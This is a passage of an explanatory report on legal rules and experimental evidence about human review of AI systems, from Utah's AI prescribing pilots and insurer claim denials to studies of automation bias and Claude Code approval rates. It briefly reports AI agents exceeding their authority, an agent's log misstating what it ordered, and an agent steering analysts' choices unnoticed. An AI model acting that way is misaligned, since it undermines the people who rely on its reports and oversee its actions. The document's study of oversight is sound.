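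In England, a lawyer who gives a court false material is in contempt only if they know it is false or lack an honest belief that it is true. A lawyer who is merely careless may still have to pay the other side's wasted costs, and will likely be referred to the regulator. The judges also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure that everyone follows the rules, and expect to ask in future cases whether those leaders did so. A managing partner who buys an AI agent for the whole firm may have to show how the firm checks the agent's work.

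### Can an AI agent give legal advice?

American states generally let only licensed lawyers practice law, so a company that sells AI legal advice without a lawyer risks breaking the law even if the advice is good. Anyone may publish general legal information, but the boundary between that and legal practice is unclear because states define legal practice differently. Explaining eviction law is usually safe, while telling a particular tenant to stop paying rent is much closer to legal advice.

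The FTC avoided that question when it pursued DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". It accused the company of deceptive advertising, alleging that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order finalized in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and may not claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The order didn't forbid the company to use AI for legal work.

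England reserves less work for lawyers. Normally only authorized people may conduct a court case, but anyone may give general legal advice. In May 2025 the solicitors' regulator authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses collect small debts through the courts. The AI can't propose case law, and it needs the client's approval before each step. The firm's solicitors remain accountable. Some of the human judgment therefore comes from the client, who can assess whether to pursue a debt but may be unable to spot a legal mistake.

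### Can the doctor check the software's reasoning?

In US medicine, the maker of advice software faces lighter regulation if a doctor can check the basis of the advice. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, some of this software does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it before it goes on sale. The agency's current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to a transcript of the guidance, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software escapes device regulation only if its maker intends it to:

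- work without analyzing medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing;
- display or analyze medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines;
- support a health professional, not a patient, with recommendations;
- let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it.

To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in studies. The software should also alert the doctor when the patient's data are missing or unexpected. A doctor who sees that the program had no kidney results, for example, has a reason to question the dose it suggests.

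The FDA also considers whether the doctor has time to think. It doesn't intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA considers it a device. The agency reasons that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to review the basis for a warning and more likely to follow it.

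The FDA's 2026 guidance is more relaxed than the previous version. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes it as part of a more hands-off approach. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means software doesn't have to list bad options just to show more than one. But a doctor who sees one recommendation has less reason to stop and compare than one who sees three.

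The rule concerns whether a doctor can check the software's advice. It doesn't require the doctor to check it, and the FDA doesn't normally supervise how doctors practice. The FDA can act against a maker that sells software without a required FDA review. A doctor who follows bad advice and harms a patient may face a malpractice claim and discipline from the state medical board.

### Illinois keeps the therapist human

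Illinois adopted a much stricter rule for mental health in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. It may also help with scheduling, billing and notes, but a therapist needs the client's written consent to have it record or transcribe a session.

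The act also forbids companies to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials are exempt. The act probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that discusses someone's breakup if its maker doesn't present it as therapy, even if the user treats it that way.

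The act protects clients from software that misses signs of a crisis or encourages a harmful belief. But someone who can't find or afford a therapist still gets no human judgment, and may end up using a general chatbot that no therapist oversees. A rule that let AI hold some conversations under close supervision might serve that person better, if the supervision actually happened.

### How Utah is removing doctors from the loop

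Utah is testing whether AI can handle some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state's AI office and a profession's regulator can jointly relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, and can extend this twice for the same length. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose of doing so is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

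The first of these prescribing pilots, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of common medicines for chronic conditions. The AI checks for side effects, allergies and drug interactions, and must pass complicated cases to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* gives "doctor, not device" as the principle behind the pilot.

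According to Healthesystems, the original plan was for a doctor to approve renewals for the first 250 patients before they went to a pharmacy, and for doctors to review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they had gone out. In the last phase, doctors would check only random samples. Utah has since required Doctronic to fill 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, and to get the AI office's approval, before that group can move to the next phase. The change is sensible because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure pills prove little about how the AI handles other drugs.

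In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the pilot. They wanted it suspended immediately, but the state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot was already safe because a doctor still approved every renewal.

That answer dealt with the first phase, but the doctors worried mainly about what would follow it. The early results also provide little evidence of how safe the AI would be without clinicians, because clinicians authorized every prescription. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, the risk was at most "minor-to-moderate".

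A second pilot goes further, because the AI decides on a patient's first treatment. In October 2026 Utah let Nolla Health's app prescribe creams and other topical medicines for acne, at prices starting at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. It is open to adults whose acne isn't severe. The oversight has three stages:

1. **The first 100 patients.** A doctor reviews and approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
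2. **Up to the 500th patient.** The AI issues prescriptions on its own, and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes this stage as covering 500 patients.
3. **After that.** A doctor reviews a sample of prescriptions each week.

The pilot is due to end on October 5, 2027. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, they would disagree with the AI on four of the first 100 patients. Some of those disagreements might be harmless, such as a preference for a different cream, so the agreement rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

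The first stage is also too short to detect rare mistakes. If doctors found no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they found none in 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream, where a bad choice often only irritates the skin, but it would be much too high for a blood thinner. Utah's office seems to recognize this, because it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer could do more harm or would be harder to reverse.

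Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries the name and license of a human doctor. In the refill pilots, that doctor may approve a refill directly or through a "protocol that physicians set for the AI system". In the later phases, a doctor's name can therefore appear on a prescription that the doctor has never seen. No human has then considered whether the patient should still take the drug, although the patient has someone to hold responsible.

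Utah at least requires a company to have malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to insure itself, so that someone can pay if a patient is harmed. The company may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and patients keep their normal right to sue. The state can end a pilot at any time. Patients are much better protected under these terms than customers are under most AI vendors' contracts, which cap the vendor's liability.

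Federal law may still be an obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. She asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if it needed the FDA's permission, whether it had that permission before the pilot began. Nolla's AI analyzes photos of patients' faces and serves patients directly. Under the FDA's guidance, software with either feature can't avoid device regulation by qualifying as decision support.

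### Health insurers may not let AI deny care

Insurers use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, which usually determines whether they pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the patient's own history and the treating provider's recommendation. An insurer can still let AI approve treatment.

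Other states have followed with rules that vary in strictness. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for such a denial, so a brief look by a reviewer might be enough to comply. Texas forbids automated systems to make these decisions even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. Arizona's wording is the best of the three because it describes what the doctor must do, whereas a ban on automation can lead to arguments about whether the software decided or only advised.

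State laws generally don't cover employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, as many large American employers do. For Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance program for older people, federal rules require a doctor or other suitable professional to review denials based on medical necessity. The government clarified in 2024 that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

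Two lawsuits show why legislators were worried. The first, filed against Cigna in California in July 2023, concerns the company's PxDx system, which compared diagnoses with a list of approved procedures and flagged mismatches. ProPublica had reported that Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 denials took 10 seconds.

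Cigna responded that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it checked claims only after patients had received treatment, so it didn't stop anyone from getting care. A patient could still face an unexpected bill, though. The central complaint, that the doctors didn't really decide anything, doesn't depend much on whether PxDx was AI. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna had promised in its plan documents that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge found it plausible that approving denials in bulk broke that promise.

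The case against UnitedHealth, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns older patients who needed nursing care after leaving the hospital. The families allege that the company overrode the patients' own doctors and cut off payment based on nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care. They allege an error rate of 90%, based on how often patients won when they appealed, but no review time like Cigna's 1.2 seconds. UnitedHealth says that the program is only a guide and that its medical directors make the coverage decisions.

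The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the 90% figure describes a small group. Of 100,000 patients who received a denial, about 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Those 200 probably had stronger cases than average, so the 90% rate can't be applied to all 100,000 denials. Some of the other 99,800 denials may still have been wrong, because someone recovering from a stroke, for example, may be unable to appeal a good case.

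In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The families could continue with claims for breach of contract and bad faith, since UnitedHealth had told patients in its documents that doctors and clinical staff would make coverage decisions. At that stage, neither judge had to decide whether the allegations were true.

Both cases depend on promises the insurers made before these state laws existed. An insurer could avoid similar claims by rewriting its documents, but that wouldn't exempt it from SB 1120. The defendants in both cases are companies, not the doctors who approved the denials. That is fair if the company set the pace, but a doctor whose own license was at risk might be less willing to deny a claim in 1.2 seconds. None of these state laws sets a minimum review time.

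### Brokers and advisers must supervise

American securities law doesn't generally require a human to choose each investment. Automated services called robo-advisers have managed people's savings for more than a decade. The companies that run them owe clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers, so they are responsible for a bad recommendation whether a person or a program made it.

Brokers must also follow the rules of FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. Under its Rule 3110, a licensed supervisor must review the firm's transactions and leave written evidence of the review, but the firm can concentrate on the riskier ones. Rule 2210 is stricter about advertising and other messages that go to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A supervisor must normally approve these before the firm uses them. If an AI agent writes a newsletter for 5,000 clients, a human generally has to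 sign off on it first. If the agent buys shares for the same clients, the review can come afterwards. It is less clear what should happen if the agent writes a different email to each client.

FINRA confirmed in June 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, it warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed their authority or take a series of steps that is hard to trace. FINRA did not require human approval of every action, but it suggested that firms consider where a human should be in the loop, restrict what agents can do and keep track of their actions.

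The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also held back from making new rules. In June 2025 it withdrew a proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize certain conflicts of interest when using predictive technology. If a broker's AI agent steers clients toward funds that earn the broker more, the SEC must rely on older duties of loyalty and disclosure.

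Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI, and it contributed to the DRCF's October 2026 statement on personal agents. British rules require large parts of a financial firm's business to have a named senior manager. The regulator can punish that manager personally if something goes wrong in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager doesn't have to approve an agent's trades but must be able to explain how the firm controls them.

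For an AI agent that trades, automatic controls on orders do more than a supervisor watching a screen, because human approval would be useless against some of the worst trading errors. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It sent nearly 1,500 orders a second for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits, and the chief executive had to certify each year that the controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule.

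The SEC also punishes firms that fail to fix known weaknesses. In January 2025 it charged the investment firm Two Sigma, whose staff had known for years that employees could change its trading models without proper controls. One employee made unauthorized changes that cost some clients money and benefited others. Two Sigma repaid clients $165 million and agreed to a $90 million penalty.

That case included a charge of failing to supervise the employee. The same charge would be harder to bring over an AI agent, because the statute applies to a failure to supervise "another person" who breaks the securities laws. If an agent misled a client with no human involved, no other person would have broken the law. The SEC would probably have to charge the firm with breaching its own duties to the client, so the firm could be penalized while the individual who was supposed to supervise the agent was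 not.

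## How well does human review catch an agent's errors?

In the experiments that most resemble an approval screen for an AI agent, reviewers missed most of the errors. Paid testers in one study approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and programmers in another let through 61% of a coding agent's hidden faults. Reviewers do better when they know the subject, have time and get some sign that a particular item needs a closer look. A contract or law that merely requires a human to approve an agent's actions doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

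### Lessons from the cockpit

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, volunteers watched gauges during a simulated flight, and some also had a computer that warned of problems. When the computer failed to warn them, these volunteers missed 41% of the problems, compared with 3% for those who had only the gauges, according to the blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026).

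*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, as those volunteers did. In an error of commission, they follow the software's wrong advice, as when an employee approves 1,000 chairs because the purchasing agent proposed them.

According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covering aviation, medicine and the military traced both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of such errors with real patients. Clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

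### Are a human and an AI better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a human working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations. The pair usually did better than the human alone, though some summaries, such as Martech Zone's, wrongly report that it did worse than either one alone.

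Whether people and AI were more accurate together than alone depended on who was better at the task. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, concludes that people who do a task badly also supervise it badly. Giving them the final say can therefore make an accurate system less accurate.

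Medicine provides more recent examples. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A 2026 trial summarized in *AI Consilium* found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but again doctors using AI didn't reliably beat the AI alone. These written cases favor the software, because someone has already examined the patient and recorded the relevant facts.

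Combining separate judgments seems to work better than giving one side a veto. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which found that groups of humans and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because their different mistakes partly canceled out. Keeping the judgments separate requires the human to form an opinion before seeing the AI's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. An approval screen could do this by making the employee enter the number of chairs before it displays the agent's order.

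### What doctors do with wrong advice

Some experiments give people bad advice on purpose. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
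|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good commercial product's would be, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes radiologists make in practice.

Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*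 reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the software. The trial compared flawed AI advice with correct AI advice, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without AI.

Pathologists, who examine tissue samples, resisted bad advice more often in two 2026 studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI led them to correct their own mistake. They had made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did, it seemed to make their new estimates less accurate.

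The other study, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found harm from adopting wrong AI output in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so harm occurred in 10% of the observations where the AI could have misled the pathologists. A company that reports its reviewers' error rate should also report how often the AI was wrong.

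### Does relying on AI weaken the skill to check it?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to handle its failures while taking away the practice they need to do so. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

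The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload, could explain part of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, still describes the evidence on both learning and loss of skill as scarce. There is even less evidence on AI agents, and most of it consists of remarks by users. One told researchers that their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

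### Reviewing an agent's work

That remark comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a direct test of reviewers. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. The participants knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 faults, or 39%.

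Reviewers who missed an error rarely suspected it. In 79% of these failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. This supports the Munich court's refusal to accept "users can check" as a defense for Google, since a user who feels sure has little reason to check further.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results, though practice may also have helped.

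A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, and one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden fault. These numbers are small, but someone reviewing an agent that is usually right will see many correct tasks between visible failures.

Better displays help reviewers less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant asked for a pizza, and the order also included garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, though the browser showed only two.

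The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Showing "100 chairs" next to "1,000 chairs" on an approval screen still makes sense because the mismatch is obvious. The comparison would help less with a subtler mistake, such as chairs of the wrong height.

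Many decisions don't have one right answer, and the agent's influence on these is harder to notice. For *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, an October 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic and its fellows program, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work with an AI agent to evaluate an advisory program. The program served a fictional farming cooperative, according to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). For each of several choices, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, a coin flip decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favor.

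The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the analytical decisions. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. Choosing the agent's option was not an error, because both options were defensible. But when a firm keeps an analyst in charge of such choices, the decisions may still reflect the agent's preferences rather than the analyst's.

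### Approval becomes a habit

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may pay more attention to plans, but they may also reject them because they have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught.

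Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one routine request changed into a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

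An automatic check by an AI system blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total blocked to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic ran this study to justify replacing human approval with its own automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their employer's database. Anthropic's data from real use also favor the automatic check. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the automatic check. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

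*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on habit from open-source software. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers didn't become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study had no direct measure of code quality.

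Experienced Claude Code users turn on full automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but they also interrupt more. On Anthropic's developer interface, some form of human oversight covered 87% of tool calls in simple tasks but only 67% in complex ones, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

### Is the reviewer there to catch errors or take the blame?

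In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimize flawed systems by assuming that people can. An agency can adopt a tool that nobody would trust on its own, add an official to approve its output, and blame the official when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency to justify using the tool at all, and to show through testing that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

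The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Later accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared. An office manager who has to approve 300 agent actions an hour is in a similar position, as is a Utah doctor whose name appears on a prescription the doctor never saw.

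The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a human to a system without deciding what role that person should play. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility and slowing things down. Each role needs a different design. A reviewer checking for an extra zero needs the original instruction and enough time, while a reviewer who hears a rejected borrower's complaint needs the power to reconsider the decision and the ability to explain it. If a rule requires only "human review", the company may provide someone who can do neither job.

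One good reply to these critics is that having to answer for a decision can make people more careful. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that volunteers made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The 2,184 court cases on Charlotin's list show that accountability does not always prevent errors, but nobody knows how many fake citations lawyers removed because they had to sign the filing. Another good reply is that review keeps a person available to appeal to, which helps a borrower who missed payments while in the hospital even if the loan officer rarely catches the software's mistakes.

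The experiments also suggest that review designed for the task works better. Participants in Dissanayake's study improved after seeing their results, and radiologists with more expertise resisted more of the bad advice. Green's criticism is therefore strongest against rules that accept any human presence as a safeguard. The legal tests of meaningful review are better, but they focus on the reviewer's training and authority, and a company can meet them without measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

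### Where should a reviewer spend the day?

Time limits how much even careful reviewers can check. Non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a firm's AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 20 of them wrong. Checking every action, at 30 seconds each, would take 8.3 hours. If 50 of the actions are irreversible, checking only those, at five minutes each, would take 4.2 hours.

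For the quick check, the table uses a detection rate of 13.6%, from Anthropic's test, and then 5%, the rate for testers who had already seen many requests. For the longer check, it uses 39%, from Dissanayake's study. These rates come from different programming tasks, so they are only a rough guide to purchases or payments. The table also assumes that mistakes are equally common among all actions, so the agent makes 400 errors over 20 working days, 20 of them irreversible.

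| Plan | Detection rate | Hours | Errors caught, of 400 | Irreversible errors caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything for 30 seconds | 13.6% | 167 | 54 | 3 |
| The same, with a tired reviewer | 5% | 167 | 20 | 1 |
| Check only irreversible actions for five minutes | 39% | 83 | 8 | 8 |

Checking everything catches more errors, but the firm could have reversed most of them. At the 13.6% rate, checking only irreversible actions prevents more loss if an irreversible error costs over ten times as much as a reversible one. With the tired reviewer, the threshold is about three times. A $5,000 payment to a stranger, for example, costs 250 times as much as a wrong order that takes $20 of staff time to cancel.

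The table leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly blocked 3% of the 980 correct actions each day would hold up 29 of them to catch fewer than three errors. Delays to office furniture would be annoying, but delays to urgent medicine could do more harm than the errors.

Reviewing only irreversible actions could take even less time. Only 0.8% of the tool calls that Anthropic classified appeared irreversible. At that rate there would be eight such actions a day, which a reviewer could check in 40 minutes. Agents that make payments would take more irreversible actions.

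### Limits, delays and samples

Under the targeted plan, nobody reviews the other 380 errors, and 12 of the 20 irreversible ones still get through. The firm needs other protection against both groups.

A **spending limit** works even when no one is paying attention. A $10,000 cap would have stopped the chair order every time, but not a smaller mistake, such as a $7,500 order for 150 chairs.

An **undo period** makes an irreversible action reversible for a while. The firm could hold each order for two hours before sending it, or a cloud provider could keep deleted data for a week. PocketOS would probably have recovered its database if its deleted data had been kept that long. The delay helps only if something flags the mistake in time, such as an alert that an order is ten times the usual size. It is also harmful when a price is about to rise or a payment is due that day.

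**Sampling** is a poor way to stop individual errors but a good way to estimate how many there are. If the reviewer spent the same 83 hours on a random sample of 1,000 actions, the sample would contain about 20 errors, and the reviewer would catch about eight. The firm might conclude that its agent makes errors 0.8% of the time, when the true rate is 2%. It can correct for this by planting known errors in the sample. If the reviewer finds 39% of the planted errors, the firm can divide the eight real errors found by 0.39 to estimate that the sample contained about 20.

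Requiring approval only for irreversible steps makes the best use of a reviewer's time, but it relies on identifying those steps correctly. The agent shouldn't be the only one to decide which steps are irreversible, because an agent that misunderstands a command may also misjudge its consequences. The payment or storage system can instead hold those steps until a reviewer approves them.

Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI combines several of these methods. It starts with limits on an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, followed by human approval at significant checkpoints, technical controls such as testing, and training for users, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI). Automated systems can also flag unusual behavior, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI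 Model Governance Framework at Davos*. Limiting the agent first is sensible because it leaves the firm fewer actions to review.

The framework also recognizes automation bias as a growing problem with more capable agents. IMDA advises organizations to audit regularly whether human oversight remains effective. This is close to Green's proposal, but the framework is guidance, while Green would require evidence that oversight works before anyone uses the system. An audit that only counts completed approvals would not detect a reviewer who approves everything. The furnishing firm could instead plant an order for 1,000 chairs against a request for 100, with the payment switched off, and see whether the office manager approves it.
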